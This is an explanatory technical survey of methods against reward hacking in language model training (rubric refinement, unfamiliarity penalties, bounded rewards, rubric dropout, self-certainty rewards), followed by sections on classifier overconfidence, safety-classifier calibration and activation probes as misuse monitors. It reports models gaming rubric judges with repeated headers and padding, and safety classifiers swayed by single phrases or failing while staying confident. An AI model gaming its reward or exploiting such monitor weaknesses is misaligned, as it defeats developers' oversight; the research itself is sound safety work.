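*Rubrics* are a common alternative to a single learned score. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "identifies the condition as a medical emergency". A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

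Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric, or any other proxy, mainly needs to be accurate among the best responses. In their simplified model, the true rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy may put the responses in the wrong order, but its scores have the same even spread. Training with the usual KL penalty then reweights the responses by exp(score/β). If g(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy score u, the average true reward after training is

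∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The KL divergence depends only on β, so it is the same whichever responses the proxy misjudges. The exponential gives high scores nearly all the influence. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by score make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the bottom half make up 0.7%. The formula gives these average true rewards, starting from 0.5 before training:

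| Proxy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order fully correct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Best tenth correct, the rest in reverse order | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Reversing the worst half loses almost none of the gain, while reversing the best half loses most of it and makes further optimization harmful. The last proxy is wrong about 90% of responses, yet under strong optimization it does nearly as well as a perfect one. However, in this model equally good responses always get equal scores, so a proxy can't favor length or apologies among responses of the same quality.

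The original model rarely produces excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. A conventional reward model trained on such responses may learn the stronger models' style instead of what makes the responses good. Rubrics are less prone to this because their criteria name specific content. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric for each prompt, then used that rubric to score a pool of strong responses. GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses and turned their differences into new or sharper criteria. The researchers could repeat this process with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two very good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

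The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on these rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the finished Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
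| Refined on four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four excellent, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was deliberate, to remove any mismatch in preferences, but it means the win rates can't show whether those preferences were right. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, are better evidence. They rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

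Even the refined rubrics were poor at comparing strong responses. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 48% to 49% of such pairs, up from 40%, compared with about 69% of pairs of weaker responses. Ties counted as errors, so 49% isn't the same as guessing. In longer training runs, win rates still declined eventually, though much later than with the first rubrics. The method also requires several responses from stronger models for every prompt, which a frontier developer may not have.

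### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and lower the scores of responses unlike those it can judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n sampling. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. On an unusual response, the predictor tends to make larger errors. The method picks the response with the highest value of

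reward − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, a response with a reward of 3 and a squared error of 2.5 loses to one with a reward of 1 and a squared error of 0.2.

In the clearest example, a word problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. Raymond therefore does 200 − 100 = 100 pounds more than David. One response used numbered steps but took Raymond's amount to be half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, and concluded that the difference was 50. The reward model scored it at the 99.8th percentile, but with the penalty it fell to 996th of 1,000 responses. On another problem, the penalty raised a short correct answer from 976th to first.

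In the main experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. The predictor was trained only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

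On GSM8K, the reward alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses, and adding the penalty raised the result above that peak. On the other two tests, the reward model was so unreliable that the penalty worked best alone, which meant choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward.

The wrong laundry answer also ignored the required answer format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it was unfamiliar to the predictor. Some of the gain may come from rejecting badly formatted answers. The predictor could miss arithmetic mistakes in a familiar format. It would also miss an overrated output that the model writes half the time, like the one in Wahi's second example, because it would learn that output well.

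The penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response, and training it requires prompts but no human labels. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for smaller ones), apparently because they also predicted activations well on unusual responses. Predicting a random network's activations instead of the reward model's gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9%.

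Disagreement between several estimators can serve the same purpose as prediction error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers rewards where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or where human ratings vary. In simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, by up to 93.6%, though the human ratings were simulated. The method assumes that reward errors are larger where uncertainty is higher. If all the estimators learned the same mistake from the same data, they would agree and the reward would not be lowered.

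### Adjusting to the scores near the top

A fixed penalty can be too cautious on prompts where the reward model is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore set the level of caution separately for each prompt, using only the scores of its n candidate responses. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and take the K highest, where K is about √n. Their estimate is

κ = average over the top K of log[(1 − next score below the top K) / (1 − score)].

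It is large when some top scores are much closer to 1 than the score just below the group. (The paper calls this a heavy tail, although a score with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense.) The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, and draws a response with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(score/λ), which strongly favors the highest scores. At α = 2, it is linear. With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a score of 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.7 times under the linear one.

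Suppose n is 16 and the five highest scores are 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55. Then κ is 0.06 and, with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.39. If the top score were 0.99 instead, κ would rise to 0.99 and α to 1.91. A single suspiciously high score is therefore enough to make the choice much more cautious.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on three sets of math and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while the linear rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally reached higher accuracy than the linear one without the later decline. The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses, and κ₀ and λ need tuning. The adaptive rule also can't distinguish a brilliant answer from an exploit, because both can produce one score far above the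 others.

### Bounding the reward

In reinforcement learning, a simpler option is to limit how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model would prefer the new response to the reference. Going from the reference's level to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward. Going from 4 points above to 6 adds only 0.016, and no score, however high, can add more than 0.018 beyond that 4-point level.

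They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answers after one pass through the data with its answers from before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. The model trained on ordinary rewards won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on bounded rewards won 70.8%. Simply capping rewards at 5 also reduced the damage.

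Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a win rate of 0%. That average rises as training raises the scores, and the upper limit rises with it, so the model always gains by pushing scores higher. This is probably why a fixed ceiling worked better.

Some of the benefit comes from more stable training rather than from distrust of high scores. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. The bound helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo the bound. For example, two responses that are 6 and 9 points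 above the reference get bounded rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9999, but in a group of just those two, their advantages would be as far apart as if the rewards were 6 and 9.

### When the best answers tie

A hard ceiling has the opposite problem. If the ceiling is 5, responses that deserve 6 and 9 both get 5. If every response in a group reaches the ceiling, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

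Rubric rewards have a ceiling, because a response can't do better than meet every criterion. A fixed rubric therefore becomes less informative as the model improves, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found. *RuACT* (2026) counted how often individual criteria failed to distinguish between responses while a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions. In 36% of cases every response in the group met the criterion, and in another 25% none did, so about three fifths of the time the criterion couldn't help rank the responses.

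Restoring the missing advantages numerically doesn't help. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added imaginary responses with zero reward to groups in which every real response was correct. Adding k of them to eight correct responses would give each correct response an advantage of √(k/8), which is 0.35 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 8. But all eight would get the same advantage, so it wouldn't distinguish the best response from the others. Every version did worse than ordinary GRPO, and larger advantages didn't consistently improve the results.

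In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead look for real differences between tied responses. When all eight responses to a prompt tie, their method divides them into four pairs and asks a judge model which response in each pair is better. The judge sees each pair once in each order. If it picks the same response both times, that response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise, both get zero.

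Adding this step raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a harder subset of HealthBench, from 36.4 to 39.0. Scores also rose from 44.4 to 74.7 on a test of instruction-following, but fell from 47.1 to 44.2 on a test of diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences may be chance. The judging takes little extra compute because it only happens when a whole group ties.

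### Changing the criteria during training

If the grading criteria never change, a model can learn a shortcut that satisfies some of them and use it on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how much damage this does. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, where both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

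Without any defense, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score, used as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, many answers consisted of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the judges' scores, but not why one fell as the other rose.

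Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, so training gets a noisier signal from a lead that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why rubric dropout might work, not an established explanation.

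The table shows average results from steps 400 to 600, when the damage was greatest. An overclaim is a criterion that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical overclaims | Science gold score | Science overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

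Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. Peak medical scores were nearly the same, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who can afford regular checks with a stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is more useful when frequent checks are too expensive. In this study, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge.

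The method requires no extra judging, and scores on the training rubrics barely changed. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a gold score of 27.0%. The extra weight may have increased the pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

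Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so further improved gold scores on both subjects and at all three model sizes tested.

### The case against caution

Caution can prevent improvement as well as damage, as with the linear rule in Best-of-Tails, which plateaued early. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can also increase reward hacking during later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version against a group of learned reward models. Their measure of hacking damage was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the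 middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

The evidence for this claim is weak. Three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of coming out in increasing order. The penalty in the later training also increased with β, so the earlier training wasn't the only difference between the runs. The damage measure adds up the periods when the proxy reward had grown more than accuracy, relative to their starting values, but most of the time accuracy had grown more. With the lowest β, this difference reached about −3 million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

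The proposed explanation also has problems. According to the paper, a higher β makes a model's responses less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the appendix proves that variety, measured by entropy, increases with β or stays the same, and the three models in the experiment had almost identical entropy before the later training. The result is a reason to test cautious training before relying on it, but not a reason to avoid it.

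A more solid argument is that some reward errors help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that giving a mediocre response too low a reward can speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, training raises a response's underlying score, from which the model computes its probability, at the rate

probability × (reward − current average reward).

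Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the model's score for the mediocre response initially rises 89 times as fast as its score for the best one. Soon the model writes the mediocre response almost every time, and training nearly stalls. If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the model moves directly toward the best response. This can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

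The proof assumes a single prompt and exactly computed updates. It also treats the responses as unrelated, whereas learning a mediocre response can help if it resembles the best one. Shang and colleagues therefore tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on following two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could leave the model following only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. But in some other cases with one easy instruction, the model learned both only with half credit.

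Bounded rewards can remove most of the incentive to turn a good response into an excellent one. On the curve that Fu and colleagues use, responses that score 3 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.95 and 0.998. If the reward model's scores are right, the second response is much better but earns less than 0.05 more.

### Matching the design to the error

These methods have mostly been tested on different tasks, so their gains can't be ranked. The kind of error in the reward is a better basis for choosing among them, and a developer can often identify it by having people or a stronger judge read the highest-scoring responses alongside some that score a little lower.

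If the top responses are all good but tied or in the wrong order, the reward needs sharper criteria or direct comparisons between responses to tell them apart. A ceiling on the reward would make this worse, and a penalty for unfamiliarity might reject the most original answers. The unfamiliarity penalty is better suited to cases where the top responses are strange and rarely appear in ordinary samples. It needs testing on each new kind of task, including against a version that uses the penalty without the reward model, since the reward model may be doing more harm than good.

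Bounding the reward is suited to PPO training in which a few huge rewards dominate or the critic becomes unstable. It limits the reward an exploit can get, but doesn't make a good response score higher than the exploit. Rubric dropout is suited to countering shortcuts that satisfy only a few criteria. It would do little if the judge scored some answers too high on every criterion, such as those that sound confident, because the bias would remain whichever criteria were dropped.

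None of these methods reliably fixes an overrated response that is already common. The reward model or rubric has to change, and until it does, more optimization will only make that response more common. If a model is instead stuck on partly correct answers, giving less partial credit may help, provided the model already produces some fully correct ones.

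## Classifier confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence can come very close to 100% on an input unlike anything in its training data. Confidence can't exceed 100% because it is a probability, so it has an upper limit, just as bounding a reward limits the score a strange response can get.

### What a softmax measures

A classifier computes a logit for each class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

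p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)),

and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If "cat" has a logit of 2 and "dog" has a logit of 0, the confidence in "cat" is 88%. Logits of −48 and −50 also give 88%, even if such low values occur only when a picture looks like neither animal. The softmax also has no option for "none of these", so the two probabilities for a photograph of a teapot still add up to 100%. A confidence of 88% is only a relative preference for "cat" over "dog", by about 7 to 1.

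A classifier's confidence can rise without any new evidence. In a linear classifier with no constant terms, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values, so multiplying every pixel value in a picture by five multiplies every logit by five. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits becomes a gap of 10, and the confidence rises from 88% to 99.995%, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

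*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks eventually become highly confident as inputs move farther from the training data. The theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear steps are of a few simple kinds, chiefly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

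Such a network is linear in pieces. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which traces a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

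α × s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k depends on the direction of x, and a_k is a constant. The class with the steepest slope ends up ahead, its lead grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose the final region begins at α = 10, and the logits there are 0.3α for "cat" and 0.1α + 5 for "dog". At α = 10, "dog" leads by 3, which gives a confidence of 95%. The two classes tie at α = 25. By α = 60, the prediction has changed to "cat", which leads by 7, and the confidence has risen to 99.9%.

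The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes the same weights, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the steepest slope. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but here it only means that inputs must be farther from the training data before confidence becomes high, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit.

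The most restrictive assumption is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues didn't need to scale images far to get high confidence. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers moved those values back into it, confidence stayed above 95% for more than 98% of the images.

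Other kinds of network extrapolate differently. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the farther an input is from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that infinitely wide, fully connected networks with at least one normalization step have bounded outputs however far the input is from the data. The ReLU theorem doesn't carry over to language models, because they also have normalization steps and their attention blocks aren't piecewise linear. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 4.6 between the logits is enough for 99% confidence.

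### Unrecognizable images

Researchers already knew that image classifiers could be very confident about meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring image for each class. It made random changes to one of these images, and the result replaced the stored image for any class on which it scored higher.

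For each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. A classifier of photographs with 1,000 classes was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence was only 22%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. Evolving regular patterns instead gave a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

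Many of the patterns contained a feature typical of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. One would expect this from a softmax, since red stitching favors "baseball" over the other 999 classes even if there is no ball. Repeating a detail tended to raise the confidence slightly. The researchers also retrained the digit classifier with an extra class for fooling images, but evolution still found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

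### Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar inputs

Those images came from a search for high confidence, so they don't show how confident a classifier is on unfamiliar inputs that nobody selected. Hein and colleagues measured both cases, and the table shows the results for their digit classifier. AUROC is the probability that a random digit gets a higher confidence than a random image of the other kind, so 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart. The last column is the share of those other images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of digits.

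| Images | Average confidence | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.1% | – | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| Clothing | 65.4% | 0.972 | 12.1% |
| Gray photographs | 49.2% | 0.996 | 0.3% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 0.998 | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.031 | 100% |

A confidence of 46% on noise is far too high for a classifier with ten classes, but it is lower than the classifier's confidence on nearly all digits, so a simple threshold rejects noise. The threshold works worst on letters, which look most like digits, and on optimized images. A classifier trained on small color photographs did less well, with an average confidence of 82.5% on noise and an AUROC of 0.827.

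Confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As inputs moved further from the training data, the predictions moved closer to a constant, usually near the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data.

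This is consistent with the ReLU theorem, which concerns inputs that keep growing in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues used inputs that were of ordinary size but matched fewer of the patterns the network's weights respond to. The signal shrank from layer to layer, until the network's constant terms mostly determined the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

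A developer can use this tendency by letting the network abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class would earn an average of 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so abstaining is the best choice without seeing the input. A network whose output reverts to its constant terms will therefore tend to abstain.

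Another remedy is to train on meaningless inputs. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give every class equal probability on noise images, including versions altered to raise confidence as much as they could. Confidence on altered noise fell from 100% to 16% or less on all four datasets, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. But the classifier trained on color photographs stayed 76% confident on photographs of other kinds of objects.

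*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no confidence threshold can perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because confidence doesn't measure familiarity. For example, a digit classifier gives low confidence to a sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even though digits are familiar inputs. It can give high confidence to a letter O, which is unfamiliar, because the O looks just like a zero.

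### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 95% and 57 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 70% and 20 are right. The difference is zero in the first bin and 20 points in the second, so the error is 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the calculation needs only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer,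 which most benchmarks already provide.

A classifier can be well calibrated without giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the mistakes. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where the models' confidence was not well calibrated but still tended to be higher for right answers.

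A method can improve calibration without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant chosen on labeled data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that it reduced calibration error on a standard image dataset but didn't improve the selection of which images to classify and which to skip. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result for language models that state their confidence in words. A reward for calibration lowered the calibration error, but the models kept using a few high values and got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

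A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data may also be poorly calibrated on new data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied temperature scaling, fitted on clean satellite images, to images with heavy simulated cloud. The calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

### Language models and safety classifiers on new data

Language models tend to be overconfident even on fairly ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of several kinds of task, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, though at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, stated clearly higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

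That separation can disappear on an unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between the models, so high confidence mostly reflected which model had given the answer.

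Safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests and responses, are regularly used on text unlike their training data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a safety classifier's decision was correct. They used 13 datasets and tested each model on a dataset left out of its training. The three safety classifiers were right in only 58% to 69% of cases, averaged over the datasets. Keeping only the decisions with the highest estimates reduced the error rate to 15%, but left only 37.5% to 52% of decisions. The estimates were therefore still useful for ranking decisions on new data, even where their calibration had worsened. But finding the cutoff that gives a 15% error rate requires labels from the new data, which an operator may not have.

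A single phrase can account for most of a safety classifier's confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several classifiers a little at a time and tracked the estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe. In their example, the words "credit card details" largely determined the verdicts of conventional classifiers, and moving those words within the prompt could reverse them. Their own classifier compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text. On seven benchmarks not used in training, its calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional classifier. Its confidence still reflects only how much better one label explains the text than the other, so it can be high even when neither label explains the text well.

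Average confidence can also stay high after a classifier has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's internal representations of them, then added noise to those representations to simulate an update to the language model. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. It made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%. The noise often reversed the sign of the gap between the two logits without shrinking the gap, so many answers became wrong but stayed confident.

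This was a severe test because the noise turned each representation by about 40 degrees, if the researchers added it as their formula describes. They didn't measure how much a real update changes the representations. The experiment shows that average confidence doesn't always reveal a complete failure, but it doesn't show that routine updates cause such failures.

### Confidence as a training reward

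Because confidence often goes with correctness, some researchers have used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which removes the need for an answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, self-certainty at one position is

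−[log(N × p₁) + … + log(N × p_N)] / N,

and the reward is the average over all positions in the response. With four tokens at 25% each, self-certainty is zero. If one token has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 2.1. If the first has 99.7% and the others 0.1% each, it is 3.8. Moving the last few percent of probability nearly doubles the score, although the model would almost always write the same token in both cases.

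In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models this way on competition mathematics. All three improved at first. The best version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.5% on 12 math and science benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training. But between training steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero. In another comparison in the paper, accuracy fell less, from 69.7% to 62.7%.

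In one problem, the model had to add up all the divisors of 284 except 284 itself, then do the same with the result. The first step gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220. The fully trained model calculated that 284/2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list, checked the list several times, and got 78. Its self-certainty on this response was 101.6, higher than the 93.7 recorded when an earlier version of the same model solved the problem.

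Limiting the size of the reward didn't prevent the collapse. Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain of eight responses and 0 to the rest, so a response that was far more certain than the others earned no more than one that was slightly more certain. Accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%, because the ranking itself had become wrong. Their own method rewards a response only if it is more certain than most of the others at nearly every level, from its most certain tokens to its least certain ones. In the comparison where Intuitor ended at 62.7%, this method peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%.

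They also give an example small enough to calculate. A model's first token commits it to one of three answers: a wrong one with a probability of 80%, the right one with 19%, and another wrong one with 1%. Self-certainty is lowest for the common wrong answer and highest for the rare one. Training first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, whose share rises to 52%. It then moves probability to the rare wrong answer, and the right answer's share falls toward zero while self-certainty keeps rising. As with an overrated output in best-of-n sampling, the rare answer does little harm until optimization makes it common.

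*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, and two entropy-based rewards made them repetitive. Self-certainty was among the slowest to decline.

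To find out what such training changes, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. The early gains therefore depend on the model's confidence matching correctness before training starts.

He and colleagues found that training with majority voting, which rewards the most common answer among several attempts, was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that problems share. A change that favors the same answer everywhere, such as a preference for a particular number, receives a training signal from every problem. A change specific to one problem receives only that problem's share of the signal, which shrinks as more problems are added.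 The model then takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem, which gives the common preference more time to grow. In a small transformer, removing the direction of this shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

He et al. see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as whether a program passes its tests, because the accuracy of such a check doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

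## Activation probes as misuse monitors

Some AI companies use classifiers to detect misuse of their language models, such as for cyberattacks. A second language model can check every conversation, but this takes a lot of computation. An activation probe needs far less because it uses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

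### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the activation vector at a token, the token's score is

s = w · h + b,

where training sets the direction w and the constant b. The score is a logit, so 0 means a 50% probability of harm and 3 means 95%. The activation at a token also reflects the text before it, so even this simple score can depend on context.

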